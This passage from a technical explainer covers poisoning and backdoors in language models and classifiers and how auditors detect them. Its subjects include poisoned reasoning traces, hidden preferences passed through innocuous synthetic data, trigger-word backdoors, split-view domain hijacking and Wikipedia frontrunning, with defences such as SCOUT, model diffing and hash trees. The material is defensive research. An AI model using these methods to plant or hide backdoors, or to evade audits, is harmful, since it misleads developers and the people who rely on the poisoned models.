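Other methods of adaptation need no labels from the new source. Suppose a second hospital has thousands of unsorted messages. The developers can train the model on the first hospital's labelled messages while also pushing the model's features for the two hospitals' messages to look alike overall. They hope the second hospital's urgent messages will then line up with the first's, but the method doesn't guarantee this. Poisoned examples at the first hospital could cause some of the second hospital's urgent messages to line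 up with routine ones. The features would still match overall, and the second hospital would have no labels to check them against. A small labelled sample from the second hospital is therefore worth having for testing, even if the training method doesn't need it.

### Poisoned reasoning traces

Many developers now fine-tune models on worked reasoning, in which each example gives a question, a long series of steps and a final answer. Chaudhari and colleagues changed only the steps, usually in about 1% of the examples, and left the questions and correct answers unchanged. The resulting models showed the attacker's chosen behaviour on over 70% of prompts about the target subject, even though that subject was absent from the training questions. In one case, altered chemistry examples affected what a model recommended when users asked about online privacy. Comparing the final answers with an answer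 key would not reveal the poisoning.

Training on the poisoned collections also raised scores on three science and mathematics benchmarks by 10% to 15%. The gain presumably came from the good reasoning that made up nearly all of the data, but it gives developers a reason to keep using a dataset they should reject.

*Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier and much less successful attempt, which tried to divert a model's reasoning from one mathematics problem to another. With the largest number of poisoned examples, the diversion appeared in 63.75% of the model's reasoning but in only 14% of its final answers. The model often corrected itself while reasoning or returned to its usual method when it wrote the answer. The later attack may have worked so much better because a product recommendation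 conflicts with less of what a model has already learned than a wrong mathematical solution does.

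## Auditing a fine-tuned model and its data

An auditor checking a fine-tuned model for poisoning can examine the training data, the model, or both. The base model (the model before fine-tuning) is often available too, so the auditor can see what changed. But fine-tuning is meant to change a model, so a difference isn't evidence of poisoning.

### Ordinary fine-tuning has side effects

Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, fine-tuned three models with 1 to 2.6 billion parameters on medical, legal or financial examples. One test of the results was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that models often answer fluently but falsely. The other was a set of 200 harmful requests, which a safe model should refuse. Paramkusham then repeated the fine-tuning on deliberately altered data, with misleading statements added to many examples and some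 wrong labels in the financial set. These are averages over three runs, given in the order base model, ordinary data, altered data:

| Model and field | TruthfulQA score | Harmful requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, healthcare | 0.531, 0.462, 0.463 | 1.5%, 11.8%, 7.0% |
| Gemma-2 2B, finance | 0.531, 0.475, 0.465 | 1.5%, 4.3%, 3.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, healthcare | 0.434, 0.408, 0.417 | 8.5%, 13.3%, 12.0% |
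| Llama 3.2 1B, finance | 0.434, 0.456, 0.452 | 8.5%, 11.2%, 15.3% |

Fine-tuning on ordinary medical questions made Gemma-2 nearly eight times as likely to fail to refuse a harmful request, and fine-tuning on the altered data did no more damage overall. An auditor with only these scores couldn't tell which models had trained on altered data. Poisoned data designed to change either score might well have stood out, but these alterations weren't designed to do that.

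A scoring error can make an auditor suspect an attack. In an earlier version of the study, the scoring program searched for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe and missed every refusal with a curly one. As a result, Llama appeared to have failed to refuse 13% of harmful requests before legal fine-tuning and 70% afterwards. The corrected figures are 8.5% and 10.2%.

### What text filters look for

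When a model learns to write, its training examples have responses instead of class labels, so developers who want to screen them usually filter the text. A perplexity filter uses a language model to compute, for a text of $n$ tokens,

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\Big)$$

and removes the texts with the highest values. If every token had a probability of one in 20, the perplexity would be 20. The random tokens in Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor would score far higher. Poison has to be strange or badly written for this to work, and PoisonForge's poems about Guatemala were neither. The filter would also remove strange but honest text, such as a nurse's abbreviations.

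A judging model reads the examples and flags suspicious ones. It can catch fluently written poisoned examples, but only if something looks wrong in the text it is given. It should be given related examples together, because one poem that mentions Guatemala is unremarkable but ten out of ten would be odd.

Rewriting every response with another model should destroy any signal in the choice of words, and nobody has to find the poison first. False facts and product recommendations survive because the meaning stays the same. Rewriting also wouldn't help against the sepsis attack, which changed only labels.

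Filters catch crude attacks. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested two filters, a judging model and a comparison of word frequencies, on a poisoned dataset with an odd trigger word. Both caught every poisoned example. The judging model also flagged 6% of the clean examples, while the word-frequency comparison flagged none of them.

### SCOUT: measuring each word's influence

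A trigger can also be a word that fits naturally in the text. In *SCOUT*, Afane, Satyam and colleagues (2025) poisoned a medical classifier so that the word "fever" led it to diagnose conditions related to high blood pressure. In a second attack, the name of a fictional social network made a classifier label people addicted to social media as healthy. A perplexity filter would not flag either trigger as unusual.

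Their defence, SCOUT, looks for words with an unusual influence on the answer. It first trains a small temporary classifier on part of the suspect data. For a word $w$ in an example $x$ labelled with class $c$, it then computes

$$S(w,x)=f_c(x)-f_c(x\setminus w)$$

where $f_c$ is the classifier's score for $c$ and $x\setminus w$ is the text without the word. If the score for hypertension is 4.0 with "fever" in the text and 1.5 without it, the word's influence is 2.5. SCOUT averages this over all examples of the class that contain the word. It treats the words above a chosen percentile as suspected triggers, deletes every example of the class that contains one, and discards the temporary classifier. The developers then train the real model on the remaining data.

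The table gives attack success with 5% to 10% of the data poisoned. "Best rival" is the lowest figure among three other defences, STRIP, MDP and BTU:

| Trigger and model | No defence | ONION | Best rival | SCOUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fever", DistilBERT | 94.2% | 72.6% | 36.9% | 31.4% |
| "Fever", RoBERTa-tiny | 68.8% | 51.5% | 24.6% | 28.4% |
| "Fever", MobileBERT | 95.8% | 68.5% | 42.4% | 24.6% |
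| Network name, DistilBERT | 100% | 67.2% | 45.8% | 44.2% |
| Network name, RoBERTa-tiny | 94.6% | 68.3% | 31.3% | 28.8% |
| Network name, MobileBERT | 100% | 76.5% | 22.4% | 24.7% |

SCOUT did much better than ONION, which looks for clumsy insertions. Its lead over the best rival was usually small, although no single rival did well on both attacks. It added about 24% to the training time. Depending on the attack and the model, about 25% to 44% of the inputs containing a trigger still produced the attacker's answer. In a chatbot test, the attack succeeded 52% of the time on the largest model, which had only a billion parameters.

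Using SCOUT also requires knowing which class the attacker is targeting. Some words will lie above any percentile cutoff, so SCOUT will flag "triggers" even in a clean dataset. In the clinic's file, "bleeding" probably has a strong influence towards "urgent", and SCOUT might delete the legitimate messages that contain it. It can clean data that someone already distrusts, but it can't establish that the data are poisoned. In most of these tests, accuracy fell by about two points or less. In one, it rose from 78.8% to 93.9%, and removing some examples doesn't easily explain that increase.

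### Poison that no single example reveals

Draganov and colleagues then tested the filters on poisoned data with no trigger word and no suspicious examples. A model with a hidden liking for a country, a religion or a politician wrote 52,000 short, ordinary answers to everyday requests. The researchers removed the answers that showed this liking, fine-tuned other models on the rest, and asked each one 50 questions about its favourite country, religion and so on. Models fine-tuned on clean answers almost never named the target, but most of the poisoned models often did, even when they came from a different company than the model that wrote the answers.

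A judging model that had a full description of the attack and its target flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples. Without the description, it flagged at most 1.2% of them, compared with 7.8% of a clean dataset. These are the success rates on GPT-4.1 mini after three treatments of the data:

| Target | A random 10% removed | Informed judge | Every answer rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
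| Ronald Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

The judge was bound to find little, because the researchers had already used the same model, GPT-5.1-mini, to remove revealing answers while preparing the data. A different judge might do better. Rewriting cut three of the four success rates on this model by at least half, although Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal. It still left a strong preference behind, and it didn't help at all with the United Kingdom.

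SPECTRE and three similar methods, which look for outliers in feature space, left attack success rates at 30% to 82%. Even a classifier trained on real examples of the poison stopped only the attack about Stalin.

In the main experiments every example was poisoned, so the attacker would have to supply the whole dataset, as the publisher of a popular collection could. When the researchers mixed in clean answers, success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. Poisoning 2,000 examples out of 5,000 worked as well as poisoning 4,000 out of 10,000.

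A general liking for Catholicism affects answers to many kinds of questions, so every clean answer counteracts it a little, and adding trusted data should help against this kind of poison. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for backdoors, whose triggers rarely occur in clean data. A version of the Catholicism attack with a trigger, in which mentioning Reagan made the model favour Catholicism, worked when half the data was poisoned.

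Harmless-looking text can also transmit prejudice. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, fine-tuned models on stories and computer code that a biased model had written and that never mentioned the group it was biased against. They measured the effect with BBQ, using questions whose correct answer is "unknown" because the text doesn't give enough information, such as which of two people committed a crime. A model that gave 30 stereotyped answers, 10 answers that went against the stereotype and 60 correct "unknowns" on 100 questions would score 20 (30 minus 10).

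The stories raised the score by 16 to 25 points, depending on the model, and the code raised it by about 8. Mathematical solutions had no clear effect, perhaps because they leave little choice of words. The gains for stories and code somewhat overstate the attack's effect, since they come from whichever stage of training showed the largest effect. Two safety models that screen text for harmful content flagged some of the stories for things such as violence, but none for the prejudice they carried.

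The effect was much weaker when the stories came from an unrelated model. It fell from 19.3 to 6.6 points for Mistral, and for OLMo a rise of 13.5 points became a small decline. A company that buys synthetic data may well be training on text from an unrelated model.

Cho and colleagues report that scores on three standard benchmarks changed by at most around 0.1 percentage points, but the unit may be wrong. One of the benchmarks, MBPP, has fewer than 1,000 programming problems, so a single changed answer moves the score by more than 0.1 points, yet the reported changes are 0.03 to 0.05. Unless these are averages over several models, they look like fractions, with 0.05 meaning 5 percentage points. If so, Llama lost 12 points on a science test, which a developer would have noticed.

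They propose a way to screen the dataset as a whole. For each prompt $p_i$ and response $r_i$, a model computes how much likelier the response becomes after the model reads a sentence $s$ that states the suspected prejudice:

$$w_i=\log p(r_i\mid p_i,s)-\log p(r_i\mid p_i)$$

The average of $w_i$ over the dataset is hard to interpret without a baseline, so the auditor repeats the calculation with 20 harmless sentences of the same form, for example about volcanoes. If those 20 averages have a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.02, and the suspected prejudice has an average of 0.18, the screen flags it because it is four standard deviations above the mean and the threshold is three.

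The screen caught 15 of 24 biased datasets and flagged none of 12 neutral ones. With only 12 neutral datasets, a screen with a false positive rate of 20% would still have a 7% chance of flagging none. The screen detected the strongest prejudice in all six of its datasets and the weakest in one of six. The auditor has to guess which prejudice to test for and needs the model that generated the data, because scoring with a different model caused false alarms.

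### Localize-and-Detect: comparing a model with its base

An auditor who doesn't have the data, or finds nothing in them, can look for the misbehaviour itself. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) developed a method for auditing models that insert planted content when given one kind of task, where the auditor knows neither the content nor the task. They had helped to create PoisonForge and used its setting of 1,000 clean examples plus 10, 30 or 50 poisoned examples of another task.

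The first stage looks for tasks on which fine-tuning changed the model most. The auditor starts with a fixed list of 141 writing tasks, with up to 30 prompts for each. The base model answers every prompt in up to 64 tokens. Both models then read the same prompt and answer, and at each position the auditor records the probabilities they give to the next token. Let $p$ be the base model's probabilities, $q$ the fine-tuned model's, and $m=\tfrac12(p+q)$ their average. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is

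$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(p,q)=\frac12\sum_w q(w)\log\frac{q(w)}{m(w)}+\frac12\sum_w p(w)\log\frac{p(w)}{m(w)}$$

where each sum runs over the possible next tokens. Suppose there are only two, "river" and "jungle". The base model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, and the fine-tuned model gives them 0.5 each, so the averages are 0.7 and 0.3. The first sum is 0.087 and the second 0.116, which makes the divergence about 0.10. It would be 0 if the models agreed and 0.69 if they had no possible token in common. Averaging over all positions and prompts gives a score for each task, and the three highest go to the second stage.

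The auditor collects 90 responses from each model on each of the three tasks and searches for strings of one to six words that recur in the fine-tuned model's responses but never appear in the base model's. Words repeated from the prompt don't count. If such a string appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses, the method reports that model as poisoned. For example, "Guatemala" appeared in 87% of one poisoned model's verses.

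Sun and colleagues tested this on 108 poisoned versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. They called an attack successful if the planted content appeared in at least 60% of responses, which was true of 53 models:

| Result | All 108 models | 53 successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Target task in the top three | 73 | 49 |
| Content found when the auditor already knows the task | 64 | 49 |
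| Full method reports the right task | 56 | 45 |

The full method named a wrong task for one other poisoned model and flagged one of 30 clean models. Results on a Qwen model were similar, and the method named the right task in 61 of 108 cases. Success and detection match closely partly because both use the same 60% threshold.

One false alarm in 30 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate from about 0.1% to 17%. Even at the measured rate of 3.3%, an auditor checking a large collection in which one model in 100 is poisoned would get about six false alarms for each poisoned model caught.

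Comparing the fine-tuned model with the base model prevents many false positives. Without this comparison, the second stage flagged 107 of the 108 poisoned models but also 28 of the 30 clean ones, because any model repeats certain phrases on certain tasks. Searching only a shortlist of tasks also reduces false positives. When the researchers searched all 141 tasks, they flagged 21 of the 30 clean models.

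The full method flagged only one clean model, which had learned to write "make sure" when it summarised dialogues. False positives like this could be a serious problem in domain adaptation. A model fine-tuned on one hospital's discharge letters would probably put the hospital's name in most of its letters, which the base model would never do.

### What the comparison misses

The method misses most weak attacks. It found the right task for only 11 of the 55 models that produced the planted content in less than 60% of responses. Such a model could still mislead many people if it were widely used.

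Varied content is harder to find than a fixed phrase because no single string recurs often enough. Even when the auditor knew the task, the second stage caught only 17 of 36 models whose planted content could be any member of a category, such as any Central American country, compared with 47 of 72 models with a fixed word or sentence. One attack avoided detection by alternating among five names for the same target. Common words can also go unnoticed, as in two of the three successful attacks that planted "Birds" in verse, because the base model also writes about birds.

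The ranking of tasks becomes less accurate when the clean data cover more of the listed tasks. Sun and colleagues retrained 12 of the models with clean data from 40 or 100 tasks instead of 20. Most of the attacks still worked, but other tasks changed more than the target did, and the number of correct reports fell from eight to at most two. Extending the shortlist to ten tasks brought the number back to eight, but the second stage took 3.3 times as much work. When the clean data were 1,000 general chat examples, the original shortlist was enough to produce eight correct reports.

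The list must also include the target task. Without it, 100 of the 108 poisoned models passed as clean. For the other eight, the method identified the wrong task but found the planted content or something related to it, because those models also used that content in other tasks. A clean result therefore covers only the listed tasks. A hospital can at least add every task it uses the model for, with prompts in its staff's own words, since rewording the instructions reduced the number of correct reports from 55 to 34. The rewording also weakened the attacks, which explains part of that drop.

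The method would not find the sepsis attack at all, because a classifier that answers "urgent" or "routine" has no room for planted phrases.

### Does it help to look inside the model?

An auditor with both models' parameters can also compare their internal activity. When Sun and colleagues tried this, two internal signals ranked the target task in the top three for only 25 and 29 of the 108 models, compared with 73 for next-token probabilities. The signals did so for all 108 when the researchers measured each change against the average change in clean fine-tuned models, but this requires a clean model fine-tuned on the same task, which an auditor rarely has. In a further test, one such signal ranked the task first in clean models as well as poisoned ones, so it was detecting the fine-tuning and not the poison.

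Parameters may be more useful against backdoors. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, planted five backdoors in a four-billion-parameter model and compared several ways of turning its differences from the base model into ranked lists of words. The best method, which used only the parameters, put a word naming the planted behaviour in its top ten in 11 of 12 tests. The researchers knew which word to look for, whereas a real auditor would have to recognise it among unrelated words.

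Each backdoored model also had a control, trained on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. One method designed to find triggers ranked several of them first or second in the backdoored models, but ranked them just as high in the controls, where they had no effect. It had found words that the model had learned to recognise, so an auditor would still have to try each one to see whether it changed the model's behaviour. An attacker can also hide a backdoor from methods that compare outputs or internal activity, or from those that compare parameters, and no method withstood both kinds of evasion.

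Backdoors planted for research may be easier to find than real ones. *Diff Mining* (2026) cites an argument that models fine-tuned for one narrow purpose are unrealistically easy to detect. It also describes auditing contests in which some teams failed to uncover hidden behaviour after tens of hours, and a contest in which auditors classified only one model in five correctly.

### Data, model or both

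| The auditor has | What the auditor can do | What may go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | Filter text, audit labels, look for repeated content | Poison that looks like ordinary text |
| Fine-tuned and base models | Test behaviour, compare outputs and parameters | Behaviour that no test prompt sets off |
| Data and both models | Trace a fault to examples, retrain without them | Poison with no visible trace and an untested trigger |

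Some attacks are easier to find in the training data, and others in the fine-tuned model. A trigger phrase may be obvious in the training file but never come up in a test of the model. The hidden preferences in Phantom Transfer were almost invisible in the data but showed up readily in the models' answers. When Draganov and colleagues asked poisoned models simple questions, such as what their favourite thing was, a judging model found something odd in every evaluation. However, it also did so in 30% of evaluations of a clean model, and it was much worse at detecting preferences that depended on a trigger. Petri, an automated auditing tool that questions a model at length, hardly distinguished the poisoned models from the clean one.

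Auditors can sometimes recover parts of the fine-tuning data from the model itself. The method in *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) compares a fine-tuned model with its base and recovers implanted facts word for word, including names and numbers, without access to the training set. A fictional "Dr. Elena Rodriguez" appeared in the data for four unrelated subjects because the language model that wrote the data kept reusing her.

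An auditor with both the fine-tuned model and its training data can settle questions that they couldn't settle with only one. If a comparison of models turns up "Guatemala", a text search of the training file will find the ten poems, and perhaps show that they all came from one contributor. If the comparison turns up "make sure", a search for that phrase will find hundreds of honest summaries. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) proposes automating this work with a language model that receives the dataset, the base model and the fine-tuned model, chooses how to investigate them, and rates the risk that the fine-tuning was malicious.

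An auditor who has the data can also make the control model that most of these comparisons lack, by removing the suspect examples and fine-tuning the base model again. This would work for the ten poems, but not for Phantom Transfer's main datasets, in which every example was poisoned. For those, the auditor would need clean answers to the same requests from another source.

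## What checksums and records of origin can prove

The clinic can use ordinary data-security tools to show that nobody has changed the file since the annotators finished it. It would then have less need to search for wrong labels, although these tools can't show that the annotators' labels were correct.

### What a hash proves

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, which publishers often call a checksum. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces 256 bits, written as 64 hexadecimal characters. Changing one label in the file changes about half of the hash's bits, and nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with the same hash. If the clinic hashes its training file when annotation ends and again just before training, and the two hashes match, the file hasn't changed in between.

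An attacker who can edit both the file and the stored hash will replace both. *Caleta* (2026) points out that the security of the comparison depends on how the user obtained the expected hash. The clinic should therefore store that hash where people who can edit the file can't access it.

A hash mismatch doesn't prove an attack, because saving the same labels in another file format also changes the hash. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) notes that slightly different wordings of a text have very different hashes even if they mean the same thing.

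A single hash for the whole file also doesn't reveal which label changed. A Merkle tree, or hash tree, solves this by starting with a separate hash for each example:

$$h_i=\text{SHA-256}(\text{id}_i\,\|\,y_i\,\|\,\text{hash of } x_i)$$

Here $\|$ means joining the pieces end to end. The program hashes these results in pairs and repeats this with each new set of hashes until one hash, the root, remains. Changing any label changes the root. With 2,000 messages, the tree has 11 levels above the individual hashes, so checking one message against the root takes about a dozen hashes.

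Dahme (2026), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, applied this to an attack much like the one on the clinic. He relabelled 48 truck recordings, about a quarter of those in the training data, as cars. The model then mistook 95.7% of test trucks for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Some of the results are hard to reconcile. If the original model had recognised most trucks, overall accuracy should have fallen by about 2.5 points. Dahme also reports flipping 192 truck labels in a larger version of the attack, but the training set contained only about 182 trucks. The hash tree doesn't depend on these results. If someone changes a label after the program has computed the root, the roots no longer match and training stops.

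### Signatures, logs, versions and provenance records

| Tool | What goes in | What someone checks | What a pass proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | The exact contents of a file | Whether a new hash equals the stored one | The file hasn't changed since hashing |
| Digital signature | The file's hash and the signer's private key | Whether the signature fits the file and the signer's public key | Someone with that private key signed this exact file |
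| Access log | Who opened or changed the file, and when | Whether every change has an authorised entry | The log contains no unauthorised change |
| Versioned dataset | Each release and its hash | Whether a copy matches the named release | The copy is the release it claims to be |
| Provenance record | Sources, processing steps and people responsible | Whether the record is complete and who signed it | The signer made these claims about the data |

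A signature links a hash to a signer, but only if the user knows whose key it is. *Sentry* (2025) describes Sigstore, a signing system that has signers log in to an existing account and records their signatures in a public log. Someone who steals the key or the account can still sign.

An ordinary access log is weak evidence against an administrator, who may be able to delete entries. If each entry includes the hash of the one before it, deleting or editing an entry breaks the chain. The administrator could rebuild the whole chain, so someone else should keep a copy of the latest hash.

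Provenance records can cover training as well as data. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a signed record of the datasets and their hashes, the rules for sampling from them, the training code, the settings and the hardware, all tied to the hash of the finished model. Such a record is still only a claim that the model was trained on those data. *Training Witnesses* (2026) aims to prove such claims, including claims that certain data were not used. Some earlier cryptographic proofs of training worked only for tiny models. Even a perfect proof would not establish the quality of the data, and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) calls verification of training "hollow" without credible claims about the data.

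### Three cases

In the first case, an attacker changes the 40 sepsis labels after the annotators have finished. If the clinic has already hashed the file, the altered file won't match the recorded hash. The clinic can then find the 40 messages with a hash tree and restore the correct labels from an older version, and the log may show whose account made the change. If the attacker changes the labels before the clinic hashes the file, the hash will match the altered file and the check won't detect the change.

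In the second case, a dishonest annotator enters the same 40 wrong labels from the start. Every check in the table passes, because the file contains exactly what the annotator entered. Dahme counts a compromised annotation vendor among the attackers in his study and concludes that hashes and signatures are the only reliable defences. But a vendor's wrong labels would already be in the data when the program computed the first hash. In his comparison of defences, Dahme also says that scoring each class separately catches the attack. Statistical audits of the labels might catch it too, and if the clinic has recorded who labelled each message, it can then review the rest of that annotator's work.

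In the third case, a publisher plants ten poems about Guatemala in a fine-tuning set and then signs it. The signature is valid, and may even make users trust the data more. Poison Fountain's organisers could sign their buggy code too. But once someone finds the poison, the signature makes it hard for the publisher to blame tampering during the download. A publisher who signed with a throwaway account would be harder to trace. Developers can use the hash to identify every exact copy of the data and to look for models whose records list that hash.

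Finding the affected models is currently often impossible because they have no such records. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that only 7.1% of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face named their training datasets in the site's metadata. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) found datasets listed for 39% of the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. Widely used models seem to be better documented, but a dataset's name doesn't show which version the developers used.

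### Web datasets that change after listing

The publishers of many large image datasets release only a list of web addresses with captions, and users download the images themselves, sometimes years later. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how an attacker could exploit this delay. In split-view poisoning, the attacker buys a domain name that has expired since the publisher made the list, and can then send any picture to everyone who later downloads the dataset. The captions don't change, so the attacker looks for addresses whose captions suit the attack.

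In 2023, buying enough domains to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000, would have cost at most $60 a year. To test the effect, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of the dataset, choosing them from domains that would have cost $1,000 in total. The model they trained on this copy misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time. They also bought a few expired domains for each of ten datasets, served no images from them, and counted over 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They searched two datasets for signs that anyone had already carried out this attack and found none.

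As a remedy, the publisher can hash each image when listing it, and the user's download program can discard any image with a different hash. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the publishers, six datasets added SHA-256 hashes, and the most popular download program gained an option to check them. The hashes protect only users who check them, however. Two older face datasets already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them.

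Strict checking also discards a lot of harmless data. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original hashes. Websites had presumably resized or recompressed most of the others. A perceptual hash, which stays much the same after such changes, would keep more images, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match it.

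Publishers can avoid the problem by storing the images themselves, as *Public Domain 12M* (2024) does, but copyright often prevents this. *Theia* (2026) describes rebuilding a dataset from its links, replacing each dead link with another until the researchers had 100,000 intact images. But an intact file may not be the one the publisher originally saw.

Hashes don't help against the other attack in the paper, frontrunning, in which someone vandalises a Wikipedia page just before Wikipedia copies it for public download. Editors may repair the page within minutes, but the copy keeps the vandalism, and its hash is valid. Wikipedia copied its English pages twice a month in a predictable order, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict when it would reach a page to within about half an hour. The estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia is based on these predictions, although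 they expect that limits on editing would keep anyone from reaching that figure. They suggest copying pages in random order, or holding each copy back to give editors time to find vandalism. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50% to 90%.

### What publishers do now

Publishers can record this information in Croissant, a common machine-readable format for describing datasets. *Croissant* (2024) reports support from repositories with hundreds of thousands of datasets, and ODI, a British data institute, names Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, among the newer adopters. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) added machine-readable provenance in January. The specification keeps hashes optional but strongly recommends them for versioned datasets. It advises leaving out the hash of a file that is still changing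 until the file is final.

A dataset that uses Croissant therefore may not have usable hashes. Even in the specification, several examples labelled "sha256" are only 32 characters long, half the required length, and one is just the word "sha256".

Signing has been rare where it is voluntary. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) examined 2.02 million changes to models on Hugging Face during 2023 and found signatures on about 1,240, of which 296 were valid. On Maven Central, a collection of Java software that requires signatures, 97.1% of files were signed, but only 72.9% of the signatures were valid. These figures are three years old and don't cover datasets. When Google (2025) announced a tool for signing models, it described signing datasets as a future goal.

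### The agencies' guidance of May 2025

The most detailed official advice is *AI Data Security*, which the NSA, CISA and FBI published on 22 May 2025 with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends that organisations sign the original data with a method that quantum computers can't break, and that anyone who changes the data sign the new version. It also recommends that organisations store the data in a signed database that only allows additions, check its certificate before every training run, and stop if the check fails. These steps would catch the first sepsis attack and help to trace the other two.

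For datasets made of links, the agencies recommend the hash remedy and ask publishers to download the data again periodically to look for changes. General web crawls are harder to protect because there is no trusted original to hash. The agencies suggest trusting a caption only if it appears with the same image on many sites, and advise organisations not to use crawled data they can't check properly.

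Two other recommendations offer weaker protection than they appear to. The agencies want suppliers to certify that their data contain no known compromised material, but a publisher could sign this dishonestly or without knowing that its data are compromised. They also suggest adding enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned data. The fine-tuning experiments suggest that this may help against false facts but does little against backdoors.

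### Checking labels at the source

To catch a dishonest annotator, the clinic has to compare the labels with someone else's judgement. In redundant annotation, several people label the same messages without seeing each other's answers. The usual score for two annotators, Cohen's kappa, allows for the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of messages on which the two annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each assigned labels at random but kept the same totals. Suppose two honest annotators each call 500 of the clinic's 2,000 messages urgent and agree on 95% of them all. Then $p_e$ is 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%, and kappa is 0.87. If one of them instead calls 40 sepsis messages routine, agreement falls to 93% and kappa to 0.81, which looks like ordinary disagreement. But they may now agree on only ten of the 50 sepsis messages.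 The clinic will learn more from reading the messages on which they disagree than from kappa.

With three annotators and a majority vote, one dishonest person can't overturn a label on which the other two agree, but two who collude can. Because the colluders always agree with each other, the honest annotator looks like the careless one. Assigning annotators at random makes collusion harder. If two of 20 annotators collude and the clinic picks three at random for each message, it will pick both colluders only 1.6% of the time, so they should control fewer than one of the 50 sepsis labels. Five colluders would control about seven, and ten would control 25, enough to leave the labels evenly split.

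These figures assume 20 separate people. One person with ten accounts has the same power as ten colluders, and a vendor that supplies all the annotators can change every vote. Honest annotators can also agree on the wrong label if they are given the same bad instructions or copy their answers from the same AI model.

The clinic can use seeded check items, which are messages whose correct labels it already knows, to see who mislabels them without relying on agreement between annotators. If it chooses 40 at random, about one will concern sepsis. An annotator who mislabels 80% of sepsis messages and is otherwise accurate has a 45% chance of getting all 40 right, and a single error would look like an honest mistake. If the check items include ten sepsis messages, the chance of getting them all right falls to about one in ten million. To choose such items, the clinic has to know which ability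 to protect, as it does when testing a model.

Colluders can defeat this check too if everyone receives the same check items. They can compare their messages, treat any that all of them received as probable tests, and label those correctly. The clinic can make this harder by giving each annotator different check items and replacing them often.
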